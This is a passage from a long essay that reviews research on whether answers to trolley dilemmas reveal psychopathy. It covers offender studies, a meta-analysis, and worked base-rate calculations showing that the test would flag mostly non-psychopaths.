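The design explains some of this. Two of the four versions are rescues that require no sacrifice, which almost anyone would carry out, and in Dickinson's model the typical respondent scores about 90%. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, there is little variation for personality to explain. However, Dickinson reports that the link did not appear in the versions that require a sacrifice either.

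Dickinson's null result fits fairly well with Bartels and Pizarro's findings. Their three stories about diverting a danger had correlations of .16, .09 and .06, so a study that used only switch stories was likely to find little. With 2,463 people, his study would very likely have detected a correlation as high as .16, which suggests that the true figure for the switch is lower, at least with the short personality scales he used. The result is strong evidence against using the switch as a test, but weak evidence about the footbridge, because none of his stories involved pushing anyone.

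Dickinson did find signs of dark traits in answers to other dilemmas, which the popular test leaves out. People who scored higher on any of the four traits were more likely to pull the lever when it would only exchange one set of deaths for an equal number. Those who scored higher on psychopathy or sadism were also more likely to leave people to die when saving them required no sacrifice. The result for sadism, which Dickinson had predicted, came mainly from the American half of the sample. Neither choice saves extra lives, so these answers look more like indifference or a taste for harm than willingness to make a sacrifice.

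### Why the results differ

The number of stories probably explains some of the spread. Bartels and Pizarro used the most and found the strongest link, while Takamatsu used six and Pasion and colleagues used five. The kind of question also matters. In *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Cacace, Simons-Rudolph and Dubljević (2022) dropped the dilemmas and asked 825 students what mattered to them when deciding whether something is moral. Students with higher psychopathy scores cared slightly less than others about whether people's conduct caused happiness or suffering (a coefficient of −.10). People who accept sacrifices because they care about outcomes should care more about this than others do.

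The wording of the question after the story can affect the result. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted answers to "Would you" questions but not to "Is it acceptable" questions. Glenn and colleagues, however, had earlier asked whether the act was morally appropriate and still found a link.

Researchers also disagree about which psychopathic traits predict sacrificial answers. Fagan and colleagues found that primary traits did and that secondary traits, which are impulsive and antisocial, did not. They cite Patil's study as finding the same. Pasion and colleagues used a different questionnaire and found nearly the reverse. Disinhibition, which covers impulsiveness and poor self-control, had a larger coefficient (.19) than meanness (.13), and boldness made no difference. In the Chinese sample,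 the two sides of psychopathy had almost equal correlations of .09 and .11. Hauser and colleagues concluded that some components of psychopathy push people's answers in opposite directions, in which case a total score would hide some of their effects. People with the same total can be mainly callous or mainly impulsive, and researchers haven't settled which group the dilemmas detect better.

Gender accounts for only a small part of the link between psychopathy and accepting sacrifices. Men in Bartels and Pizarro's study scored higher than women on psychopathy and also accepted more sacrifices, and Takamatsu found the same two differences. But when Bartels and Pizarro controlled for gender and participants' wish to look good, the link weakened only from .38 to .34.

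The quality of online samples is harder to allow for. Takamatsu's first study, which used only two dilemmas, began with 477 people and ended with 275 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. Most people disagree with callous statements and refuse most sacrifices, so a person who clicks at random will look unusually psychopathic and unusually willing to kill. A few dozen such people could create a correlation where there is none. They could also account for some of the pointless lever-pulling in Dickinson's data, although he removed the 102 people who failed his checks.

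Samples of students and volunteers also contain few people with extreme psychopathic traits. A correlation tends to shrink when everyone in the sample falls within a narrow range, so these studies may understate how well the test works. Dickinson chose his sample size partly to obtain at least 100 people with extreme scores, but he found no link between psychopathic traits and answers to the switch dilemma. People with severe psychopathy could still answer the footbridge dilemma quite differently from mildly callous students, and questionnaires given to undergraduates can't rule that out.

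## What diagnosed offenders answer

A test for psychopaths has to work on people whom a trained rater has already assessed as psychopathic. Few researchers have given such people sacrificial dilemmas. The two best-known studies included 14 and 24 psychopaths and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two studies that found no difference

The first study was a brain-scanning study by Glenn and colleagues, which found no significant link between PCL-R scores and sacrificial answers. Its participants were community volunteers, not prisoners, and the researchers reported the volunteers' answers only after Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2009) had asked about them in *Do psychopathic patients use their DLPFC when making decisions in moral dilemmas?* With only 17 people, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, and none of the student studies found one that large. Glenn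 and colleagues added extra volunteers, which would have lowered that threshold, but they did not give a number.

The choice of stories also makes the result harder to interpret. The ten "personal" dilemmas included the footbridge, the forced transplant and the crying baby, but also "Smother for Dollars" and "Hired Rapist", in which the harm saves nobody. The share of yes answers therefore combined approval of harming one person to save others with approval of harm that saves nobody.

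*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested 37 convicted men from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, whose offences included murder, sexual assault and theft, and 35 healthy men in whom the police had no special interest. Fourteen of the patients scored 26 or more on the PCL-R and were classed as psychopaths. Everyone answered 21 of Greene's dilemmas, seven impersonal and 14 personal, each ending with a "Would you" question.

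The three groups gave much the same answers. All three accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones. So did 672 Dutch adults who answered online, accepting 75% of the impersonal harms and 37% of the personal ones. The psychopaths' answers had no visible relation to their PCL-R scores or the types of crime they had committed.

However, the psychopaths accepted more sacrifices on average in eight of the 11 personal stories in which the harm would benefit other people. In four of those eight, the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues saw no consistent pattern because answers varied so much within each group. The difference could equally be real, but 14 psychopaths were too few to establish it. A comparison of 14 men with 23 would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally called medium-sized, only about three times in ten.

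The paper reports an average PCL-R score of 27.1 for the 14 men, with a standard deviation of 8.6. If they had all scored between the cutoff of 26 and the maximum of 40, an average that low would allow a standard deviation of less than 4. Either the figures contain a mistake or some of the men classed as psychopaths scored well below the cutoff.

### The Wisconsin prisoners

Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012), in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, suspected that earlier researchers had missed a difference by grouping two kinds of psychopath together. Psychopathy researchers have long distinguished psychopaths who feel little anxiety from those who feel a lot. The callousness of the first kind may come from an inborn emotional deficit, while the antisocial conduct of the second may be a by-product of too much emotion. If so, only the first kind should answer like the patients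 with brain damage in the 2007 study, which Michael Koenigs had also led.

Koenigs and colleagues recruited 64 men from a medium-security prison, leaving out anyone with a history of psychosis or a current prescription for psychiatric drugs. Twenty-four scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and 24 scored 20 or less and served as the comparison group. The main analysis excluded the 16 men in between. The researchers split the psychopaths into two groups of 12 by their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. Each man read 24 stories, 14 personal and 10 impersonal, with wording simplified for weak readers, and said whether he would take the harmful action. The table shows how often each group said yes.

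| Stories | Non-psychopaths (24 men) | All psychopaths (24 men) | Low-anxiety psychopaths (12 men) | High-anxiety psychopaths (12 men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal (10 stories) | 59% | 76% | 73% | 79% |
| Personal (14 stories) | 46% | 54% | 58% | 49% |
| Personal, killing one to save several (10 of the 14) | 61% | About 69% | 74% | 63% |

The psychopaths as a whole said yes more often, but mainly to the impersonal stories. The eight-point gap on the personal stories could be due to chance (p = .12). This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. Some of the impersonal stories involve no sacrifice. One is about lying on a tax return, so part of the 17-point gap on the impersonal stories may reflect a willingness to cheat.

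When Koenigs and colleagues split the psychopaths by anxiety, only the low-anxiety group accepted significantly more of the personal harms than the non-psychopaths did, as the researchers had predicted. On the ten stories that pose a real sacrifice, the difference between low-anxiety psychopaths and non-psychopaths was on the border of statistical significance. It was also small for any one man, at about 7.4 yes answers out of ten compared with 6.1. Non-psychopathic prisoners accepted most of these sacrifices too, so a test that treats refusal as the normal answer would use the wrong baseline in a prison.

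Later summaries tend to simplify this result. Fagan and colleagues, for example, write that the low-anxiety psychopaths accepted more personal sacrifices than the high-anxiety ones. The standard comparison between those two groups found no significant difference, which Koenigs and colleagues acknowledged as an apparent limitation. They then ran two other tests. One compared the same groups by a different method and came close to significance (p = .07). The other divided the psychopaths into thirds and found that the eight least anxious men accepted significantly more of the sacrifices (79%) than the eight most anxious (60%, p = .01).

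I would not put much weight on either test, because the published statistics are what one gets by treating every answer as a separate observation. Each man gave ten answers, and a man who says yes to one sacrifice is more likely to say yes to the next, so counting the answers as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is. Still, the pattern is orderly, with the middle third at 68%, and anxiety made no difference among the non-psychopaths. There may be two kinds of psychopath, but 24 men are too few to establish it.

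Koenigs and colleagues thought that the Dutch study had found nothing because its cutoff was too lenient. They checked the ten men in their own prison sample who had scored between 26 and 29, and found that they accepted 59% of the impersonal harms, the same share as the non-psychopaths. But the check covered only ten men and only the impersonal stories. Their explanation also implies that psychopathy starts to affect people's answers around a score of 30, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that it is a matter of degree, or with the correlations among students whom no rater would call psychopaths. Koenigs and colleagues described their results as the "most definitive to date", which was probably true, since the earlier evidence came from 14 psychopaths and 17 volunteers.

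### Offender studies since 2018

Researchers have since tried to explain the answers, though their studies are no larger. Łuczak and Tanaś (2021), in *Psychopathic traits and empathy*, tested 40 men from six Polish prisons and 18 male students. Nineteen of the prisoners scored above 25 on the PCL-R, with an average of 32, and the other 21 averaged 11. The men judged ten stories, each in two versions. The harm would do a great deal of good in the conflict version but not in the no-conflict version. The researchers compared each man's answers to the two versions to score his inclination to avoid harm and, separately, his inclination to bring about the best outcome.

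The prisoners with high PCL-R scores were less inclined to avoid harm than the other prisoners or the students, and they were more likely to call the decisions easy. The groups did not differ significantly in their inclination towards the best outcome. This suggests that psychopathic men say yes more often because harm bothers them less, not because they care more about the number of lives saved. The evidence for the second part is weaker, since a sample of 58 can reliably detect only large differences. The less psychopathic prisoners and the students also differed in harm avoidance, so other differences between prisoners and students affect the score as well.

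Nicole Hauser (a different researcher from Marc Hauser of the Dutch study) and colleagues studied 60 male offenders in German prisons and forensic hospitals. The men's PCL-R scores ran from 4 to 38, and half scored 25 or more. The researchers wanted to know whether psychopathic men can take a victim's feelings into account when prompted to pay attention to them. After some stories, the men saw faces showing an emotion such as fear but only had to guess the victim's sex. After others, they had to say which emotion they had probably caused. The researchers expected psychopathic traits to go with more sacrificial answers, but less so when the men had to think about the victim's feelings.

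Each of the four groups of PCL-R items predicted a different effect on the men's answers, depending on whether they had to think about the emotion. With four groups of items, several conditions and 60 men, some of these findings could easily be due to chance, so they need replicating.

Drugs that boost serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, might also lead forensic patients to give more ordinary answers than they otherwise would. Koenigs and colleagues cite an experiment in which one such drug made healthy adults accept fewer personal harms. Cima and colleagues did not list medication among their reasons for excluding people. According to PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*, a later team gave dilemmas only to forensic patients who scored 26 or more and were taking no antidepressants, antipsychotics or libido-reducing hormones. One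 of the researchers, Rijnders, called this a unique feature of the study.

### The pooled estimate

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used sacrificial dilemmas. Others tested moral reasoning by asking people to rank reasons for a decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. On these tests, a reason that appeals to a universal principle counts as more advanced than one about staying out of jail.

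Psychopathy had a weighted average correlation of .16 with sacrificial answers and .10 with less advanced moral reasoning. The abstract describes both correlations as statistically significant, but the results section gives a p-value of .11 for the second, which is above the usual threshold of .05.

The average correlation of .16, the best-known summary of how psychopaths answer trolley dilemmas, comes mostly from students and other volunteers, with few diagnosed people among them. Only two of the 17 samples, Cima's and Koenigs's, came from prisons or forensic hospitals, and they contributed 80 of more than 3,000 participants. Their correlations were .02 and .33, and the average of .19 is too uncertain to rule out zero.

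The individual results ranged from −.33 to .38, and about 85% of the variation across all the samples came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, such as students, community volunteers and prisoners, and concluded that mixing populations was unlikely to explain the inconsistent findings. I think this conclusion goes too far for the dilemmas, because there were only two offender samples to compare with the rest. Marshall and colleagues did warn that all of these comparisons had little statistical power.

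The choice of psychopathy measure made a clearer difference. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale had an average correlation of .30 with sacrificial answers across four samples, while the Levenson scale had one of .06 across eight. Both are self-report questionnaires, and two researchers using the same dilemmas could reach different conclusions depending on which one they chose. The type of dilemma also mattered, but not as Greene's theory predicts. The correlation was .06 for personal dilemmas and .09 for impersonal ones, and it reached .26 only in studies that reported a single score for both.

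There are some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. The average correlation was .18 in the 20 published samples and .03 in the seven unpublished ones, a difference that just missed significance (p = .06). Two other checks found no bias. However, only two of the unpublished samples answered sacrificial dilemmas, with correlations of .04 and .14. Most of the others took moral reasoning tests, so the gap may have more to do with those tests. Marshall and colleagues concluded that their estimates may be slightly too high, which seems fair.

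### Why psychopaths might answer like everyone else

The simplest explanation for the null results is that the samples were too small. If the true correlation is .16, a researcher needs about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, and every offender study had less than a third of that number. On this view, the Dutch and American results are both compatible with a small difference, which one study missed and the other may have overestimated, as small studies with significant results tend to do.

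Another explanation is that the dilemmas are a poor measure. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, gave a set of dilemmas to 191 undergraduates and found almost no link between their answers and psychopathic traits. The largest positive correlation was .15. They also reported reliability, meaning how well the answers to different stories agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was .43 for the ten personal dilemmas and .34 for the four impersonal ones, compared with about .90 for the main scales of one of their psychopathy questionnaires. Low reliability weakens observed correlations, so with a reliability of .43, a true correlation of .25 would show up as about .16.

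In the same study, students' psychopathy scores varied less than those of a community sample but more than those of a sample of offenders. This bears on the common excuse that students vary too little to show an effect.

Null results could also occur because offenders hide their real views, since a patient in a secure hospital has reason to sound respectable. Cima and colleagues tried to rule this out with a questionnaire that asked, for example, how important it is not to steal. The psychopaths scored about the same as everyone else, but a man who lied about the dilemmas would presumably lie about stealing too.

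### The claim that psychopaths know but don't care

Cima and colleagues preferred the explanation that people need normal emotions to act on their moral judgments, but not to make them. The psychopaths in their study had the expected emotional deficit. In a standard stress test, cortisol rose in the healthy men and the other offenders, but not significantly in the psychopaths. Yet the psychopaths distinguished between personal and impersonal harm in the same way as everybody else. Marshall and colleagues quote a version of the idea from 1962, that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music".

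This could well be true, but the Dutch study is weak evidence for it, partly because the researchers asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about conduct. Someone who knows that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong and doesn't care should be more willing to say yes, so the thesis seems to predict a difference where Cima and colleagues found none. Glenn and colleagues asked whether the act was appropriate, which suits the thesis better, and their null result fits it, though they had only 17 volunteers. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* also fits the thesis, but its participants were students.

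Sacrificial dilemmas are also an odd way to test whether someone knows right from wrong. Philosophers disagree about the answers, and Cima and colleagues chose the dilemmas partly because society has no clear rule for them. Someone can give the popular answer to the footbridge dilemma without having the moral knowledge that critics say psychopaths lack.

A more direct method asks people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. In a 1995 study by James Blair, psychopaths failed to make the distinction. But as Koenigs and colleagues point out, they rated the moral wrongs normally and condemned the breaches of convention too harshly. People with no moral sense would not be expected to do this, and the psychopaths may have been trying to look good. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* describes a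 later version of the task that forced 109 offenders to choose between the two categories, to make this strategy harder. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though IQ and some of the narrower psychopathic traits did. The paper concludes that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of newer methods for studying moral dilemmas, describes a study of whether psychopathic people misunderstand society's rules or understand them but don't share them. American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits judged either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. Misunderstanding the rules should make their answers unusual in both conditions, while not sharing them should affect only their personal judgments. The results suggest that both are involved,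 so the view that psychopathic people know the rules but don't care about them is probably too simple, at least for people without a diagnosis.

Some philosophers and lawyers have argued that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge needed for criminal responsibility. Marshall and colleagues found little support for this in their pooled results. Cima and colleagues suggested that courts should consider whether a person committed a crime "caringly" as well as knowingly. They did not say whether someone who knows an act is wrong but feels nothing about it should get a lighter or heavier sentence.

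## From a group difference to a verdict on one person

Group studies test whether psychopathic people accept more sacrifices on average, but someone who tries the footbridge question on a colleague or a date wants to know about one person. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) describes the same difficulty in court, where scientists testify about general patterns and the court must decide a particular case. A correlation can tell us something about one person, but only after we estimate how common psychopathy is and decide how many people the test should flag.

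### Ten thousand people

Imagine 10,000 adults, of whom 1% (100 people) are psychopathic. That is close to the 1.2% that studies using the PCL-R or one of its versions found in the general population. All of them answer a set of sacrificial dilemmas, and each gets a score for how readily they accept the sacrifice. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Psychopathy is a matter of degree and follows a bell curve, and "psychopathic" means the top 1% of that curve.
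- Scores on the dilemmas also follow a bell curve, and the link between the two is equally strong at every level of the trait, including the extreme.
- The test flags the 1,000 people with the highest scores, which is the top 10%.
- Everybody answers honestly. Faking would probably make all the results below worse.

Two correlations give a reasonable range. One is .16, the average across studies, and the other is .38, the highest figure from students.

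Scores here are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a score lies from the average. A person's test score is the correlation times their trait score, plus random variation with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. People in the top 1% for psychopathy have an average trait score about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of .16, their average test score is only 0.16 × 2.67, or about 0.43, while the cutoff for the top 10% is 1.28. About 19 of the 100 score above the cutoff, through a combination of their trait and luck. With a correlation of .38, their average test score is 1.01, and about 39 of the 100 score above the cutoff.

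| | Correlation .16 | Correlation .38 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic people flagged | 19 | 39 |
| Psychopathic people missed | 81 | 61 |
| Other people flagged | 981 | 961 |
| Other people cleared | 8,919 | 8,939 |
| Sensitivity | 19% | 39% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 2% | 4% |

On the average evidence, a flag raises the chance that someone is psychopathic from 1% to about 2%, so about 98 of every 100 people flagged are not psychopathic. On the most favourable evidence, the chance rises to about 4%, and about 96 of every 100 are not. For the 9,000 people who pass the test, the chance changes less, falling to 0.9% on the average evidence and to 0.7% on the most favourable.

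The cutoff explains some of this. If a test flags 1,000 people when only 100 have the condition, at most 10% of those flags can be correct, even if the test finds all 100. But a stricter cutoff would not fix the trolley test, because it would miss nearly all the psychopaths.

### Why accuracy is the wrong figure to ask for

With the stronger correlation, the test classifies 8,978 of 10,000 people correctly, an accuracy of about 90%. Clearing everyone would be 99% accurate because only 1% of them are psychopaths, so high accuracy doesn't show that a test can detect a rare condition.

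A 2026 preprint, *The Perspective-Simulating Mind*, contains real examples of this statistical problem. Participants judged either the switch or the footbridge case, and the researchers tried to predict their answers from questionnaire scores for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. A screening test would instead predict the trait from the answer, but it has the same problem.

Of the 74 people who got the switch case, 58 said that throwing the switch was acceptable. The statistical model predicted "acceptable" for everyone, so it was right about 78.4% of them but did not identify any of the 16 who disagreed. When the question was whether they would throw the switch themselves, accuracy rose to 85.1%, but only because more people said yes.

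The footbridge produced the most extreme result, with only three of 82 people saying they would push. The model predicted that nobody would, so it reached 96.3% accuracy without identifying any of the three. Those three tended to have higher psychopathy scores, but with so few people the estimate is almost meaningless. Each extra point on the psychopathy scale multiplied the odds of pushing by about 16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 310.

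The model did slightly better at predicting who found pushing acceptable, identifying two of the 16 people who did. A second model, which used six broad personality traits instead, identified four. The useful trait was a low score for honesty and humility, which Djeriouat and Trémolière had also linked to sacrificial answers. The sample of 82 was small, and a larger one might have revealed a real link with psychopathy. It would still be wrong to describe any of these models as 80% or 90% accurate at telling people apart.

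### Moving the cutoff

A tester can choose how many people to flag. The next table keeps the same 10,000 adults and changes only the cutoff.

| People flagged | True cases found (.16) | Wrongly flagged (.16) | True cases found (.38) | Wrongly flagged (.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (100) | 3 | 97 | 8 | 92 |
| Top 10% (1,000) | 19 | 981 | 39 | 961 |
| Top 25% (2,500) | 40 | 2,460 | 64 | 2,436 |
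| Top 50% (5,000) | 67 | 4,933 | 86 | 4,914 |

Lowering the cutoff finds more psychopaths but also flags many more people who are not psychopathic. Raising it avoids flagging those people but misses most of the psychopaths. No cutoff removes both errors, because the two groups' scores overlap almost completely. Which error matters more depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. A tester might accept many false alarms if a flag leads only to a longer interview, but even a few are hard to justify if a flag means somebody loses a job.

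The popular one-question version doesn't let the tester choose the cutoff. It depends on how many people say they would push, which varies widely with the sample and the wording. Only about 4% of the preprint's participants said they would push, whereas about half of the respondents in the 42-country study accepted the footbridge sacrifice. In Bartels and Pizarro's data, the footbridge dilemma alone had a correlation of .20 with psychopathy. At that correlation, if 4% of people push, the question flags 400 of the 10,000 adults, and about 11 of them are psychopathic, a predictive value of under 3%. If half push, it flags 5,000, and about 71 are psychopathic, a predictive value of about 1.4%.

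Any single cutoff shows only part of what a test can do, so researchers often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is the share of people without the condition whom the test wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. For the .38 correlation, the curve passes through 8% sensitivity at a false alarm rate of 1%, 39% at 10%, 64% at 25% and 86% at 50%. A useless test produces a straight diagonal line because it flags the same share of both groups at every cutoff, while the curve for a very good test climbs steeply towards the top left corner.

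The area under the curve summarizes this as one number, from .5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen psychopathic person has a higher test score than a randomly chosen other person. For the 10,000 adults, the area is about .62 with a correlation of .16 and about .77 with a correlation of .38.

An area under the curve of .77 describes a comparison between two people, exactly one of whom is a psychopath, which makes the base rate 50%. That situation is rare in real life, and someone on a first date has no such guarantee. The area is useful for comparing two tests on the same population, but it doesn't show how likely a flagged person is to be a psychopath.

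### A prison and an office

A flagged person is much more likely to be psychopathic in a group where psychopathy is common. Suppose the 10,000 people are male prisoners, 20% of whom are psychopathic, which is roughly the middle of the usual range. The test again flags the top 10%. About 29% of the flagged men would be psychopathic with a correlation of .16, and about 43% with a correlation of .38. These figures are far higher than the earlier 2% and 4%, although the test is the same.

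| Population | Assumed base rate | Flagged people who are psychopathic (.16) | Flagged people who are psychopathic (.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, PCL-R definition | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| General public, all instruments combined | 4.5% | 8% | 14% |
| Workers in some companies | 13% | 20% | 31% |
| Male prisoners | 20% | 29% | 43% |

The company figure comes from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, which found a rate of 12.9% in three samples of managers, purchasing staff and advertising workers. The samples totaled 668 people, and two of the three used self-report questionnaires, so the figure is weak evidence about offices in general. If the real rate were 1%, an employer who assumed 13% would think that about 20% of flagged applicants were psychopaths, when about 2% were.

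The two rows for the general public describe the same test and the same people. The predictive value is more than three times higher in the second row only because a looser definition classifies more of them as psychopathic. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites published estimates as high as 6%, 12% and even 21% for some groups, so someone could make the test look good by choosing one of those.

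Even in prison the results are poor. With 2,000 psychopathic men among the 10,000, the test would find about 285 of them at the weaker correlation and about 426 at the stronger. Picking 1,000 prisoners at random would find 200. The areas under the curve are also lower than in the general public, at about .58 and .69, because the top 20% of prisoners includes many men who are only moderately above the prison average in psychopathy. They are harder to separate from other prisoners than the top 1% of the public is from everyone else.

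A score doesn't mean the same thing in every population either. The table's figures assume that the tester sets a new cutoff for each population, so that 10% always fail. Even the non-psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin accepted most of the sacrifices. If prisoners answer more permissively than office workers, a cutoff set in an office would flag far more than 10% of them, and most of the extra people flagged would not be psychopaths. A test developer would need separate norms for each group, like those Psychopathy Is uses for its questionnaires to compare a person with others of the same age or gender.

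### What accepted tools achieve

Any test would struggle to find a condition that affects one person in a hundred, so it is fairer to compare trolley dilemmas with the tools psychologists already use. The most demanding of these is the PCL-R. *Predicting Institutional Violence* (2025) reports that in research settings, agreement between two raters who score the same person is about .87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

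A second PCL-R rater can be treated as a test of the first. If the first rater's top 1% of the public counts as psychopathic, the second rater's top 1% would include about 48 of every 100 such people. The trolley test's top 1% would include three or eight. In the prison example, about 88% of the men in the second rater's top 10% would be psychopathic by the first rater's scores, compared with 29% or 43% for the dilemmas. This comparison favours the PCL-R, because both raters follow the same manual and read much the same files. But it also shows how hard it is to screen the general public, since a test needs a correlation of about .88 with the trait before half of the people in its top 1% are true cases.

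Questionnaires are a closer comparison because they are as cheap to administer as a set of dilemmas, but they classify about 5.4% of the general population as psychopathic, compared with 1.2% for the PCL-R. If the PCL-R is right and a questionnaire identifies everyone the PCL-R would, only about 22% of the people the questionnaire classifies as psychopaths are true cases. The real share could be higher or lower, since the two figures come from different samples. Still, a questionnaire with a fixed cutoff probably also produces more false positives than true ones when researchers use it on the public.

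Questionnaires are much more reliable than the dilemmas, but Psychopathy Is presents its questionnaires only as ways to estimate a person's risk of aggressive or antisocial behaviour, not to diagnose anyone. Popular versions of the trolley test are presented as showing far more, on much weaker evidence.

Hare and his colleagues produced an intermediate tool in 1995, a 12-item screening version of the PCL-R that a trained rater can score without the full case files. It takes more work than a trolley question, but it assesses the features that define psychopathy rather than one possible consequence of them.

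### Errors in the reference standard

The worked examples assume that somebody knows which people are really psychopathic. In practice that verdict would come from a PCL-R rater, and agreement between raters outside research settings ranges from .45 (poor) to above .90 (excellent).

The size of the problem depends on how many people score near the cutoff. In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (2025), 811 prisoners averaged 22.3 on the PCL-R, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The cutoff of 30 is about 1.1 standard deviations above that average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one man in seven reaches it. Many of those men are only a point or two over, so a small disagreement in scoring can change the label.

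Suppose a second rater scores the men who reached 30 the first time. If the two raters agree at .96, as that research group's raters did when they double-scored about a tenth of their interviews, about 82% of the men would reach 30 again. At .90, about 72% would. At .45, only about 34% would, so about two out of three men whom one rater calls psychopaths would lose the label with another rater.

Ratings on the psychopathy checklist are usually more reliable than in the worst cases. *Field inter-rater reliability of the psychopathy checklist–revised* compares staff ratings of Canadian prisoners made when they entered the federal system in Ontario with ratings made when they moved to a treatment centre. Agreement was slightly better than Hare had reported, which the paper attributes partly to training and consultation. Agreement has tended to be poorer in court, where evaluators hired by opposing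 sides have often given scores that favoured their own side.

Larsen (2018), in *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment*, argues that even well-trained raters who agree that a man scores 32 can be wrong that he has the disorder, if the checklist doesn't measure what the theory describes. Larsen thinks this may be why findings about psychopaths so often fail to replicate. Researchers may be mixing true cases with men who are antisocial for other reasons, and some studies worsen the mixing by including people who score as low as 20.

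His remedy is to exclude people who don't fit the theory under test. Depression researchers do something similar when they leave out people who have recently lost a husband or wife, because they consider grief a normal reaction. In psychopathy research, a prisoner who scores 32 but feels real guilt is a false positive if the disorder is a lack of emotion, but may not be if it is a problem with attention. Koenigs and colleagues did something close to this when they separated low-anxiety psychopaths from the others.

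Defenders of the trolley test could use Larsen's argument. If half of the men in the offender studies were not real psychopaths, the dilemmas might separate the remaining half quite well, and the average correlation of .16 would be an underestimate. But Larsen draws his exclusion criteria from moral psychology. Researchers who used people's moral responses to identify real psychopaths would learn very little from finding that those psychopaths respond unusually to moral dilemmas. The criteria would have to come from something other than moral judgment, such as a measure of emotion. Larsen also acknowledges a simpler explanation for the failed replications, which is that psychopaths don't have a distinctive moral deficit.

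Unreliable raters weaken the observed correlation just as unreliable dilemmas do, and dividing by the square root of the raters' reliability corrects for this. If the raters' reliability were only .45, an observed correlation of .16 would imply a true one of about .24. The test would then identify about 25 of the 100 psychopaths in the general public, up from 19, and its predictive value would rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. The real correction is probably smaller, because most of the studies behind the .16 used questionnaires, whose items are far more consistent with each other than that.

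## What the sacrificial answer measures

Better raters would not improve the trolley test much, because part of its weakness is that people can give the same answer for different reasons. One person may be willing to push the man off the footbridge because she can't bear to let five people die, and another because he doesn't much mind killing one. Psychologists have tried to tell such people apart, first with new questionnaires and then with new ways of scoring the dilemmas.

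### Two routes to one answer

Bartels and Pizarro argued that people reach the sacrificial answer in at least two ways. Some think carefully about the dilemma. Earlier researchers had found that people with a larger working memory, and people who like to think things through, approve of more sacrifices, and Patil et al. (2021) later linked sacrificial answers to reasoning ability as well. Others have a weak aversion to killing, like the patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

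A person can say yes to the footbridge question for reasons that have nothing to do with utilitarianism. For example, a man might find the thought of pushing somebody to his death appealing in itself, whether or not it saves anyone.

If some people say yes because they care a great deal about the five, and others because they care very little about the one, then everyone in the first group is a false positive on a psychopathy test. The answer alone can't show how many of them there are. This argument does not depend on Greene's dual-process theory.

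### Do people who say yes care more about others?

A utilitarian who would push should hold other unusual views, because utilitarianism gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as one's own. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) looked for such views in four online studies of American adults, each with 190 to 283 participants, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*.

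The first study compared answers to four dilemmas, including the footbridge, with answers to six questions about dishonest conduct at work, such as an executive padding his expense account. People who accepted more sacrifices were also more lenient about the dishonesty (a correlation of .25), although it benefited only the dishonest person. Primary psychopathy, the callous side of the trait, correlated .29 with sacrificial answers and .58 with leniency, so the questions about dishonesty were a much better guide to psychopathic traits than the dilemmas were.

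The second study tested whether psychopathic traits matter more when the respondent's own life is at stake, which the results from Bartels and Pizarro's 14 stories had only suggested. In four dilemmas the sacrifice saved only strangers, and in four it also saved the respondent. When asked whether they could actually carry out the sacrifice, people with higher primary psychopathy were more likely to say yes in both sets, but the correlation was .41 when they would save themselves and .28 when they would not. People low in the trait gave about the same answers to both sets. When people were asked only whether one should do it, the gap was smaller (.24 against .16) and could have been due to chance. A utilitarian has no reason to treat the two sets differently, so at least some of the yes answers look more like self-interest than utilitarian reasoning.

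Kahane and colleagues also asked the same people how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity for poor countries. Those who accepted more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −.12), but this link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for psychopathy. The last two studies asked about duties to the distant poor and to future generations, and about choices such as whether to save one's mother or a peace negotiator. Views on these questions were almost unrelated to sacrificial answers (correlations of −.03 and −.04).

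The link with psychopathy was also unstable across the last two studies, even though both used the same four dilemmas and the same psychopathy questionnaire, with about 200 people from the same website. In one, psychopathy had almost no relationship with how wrong people thought the sacrifices were. In the other, the correlation was −.32, so more psychopathic people tended to think them less wrong.

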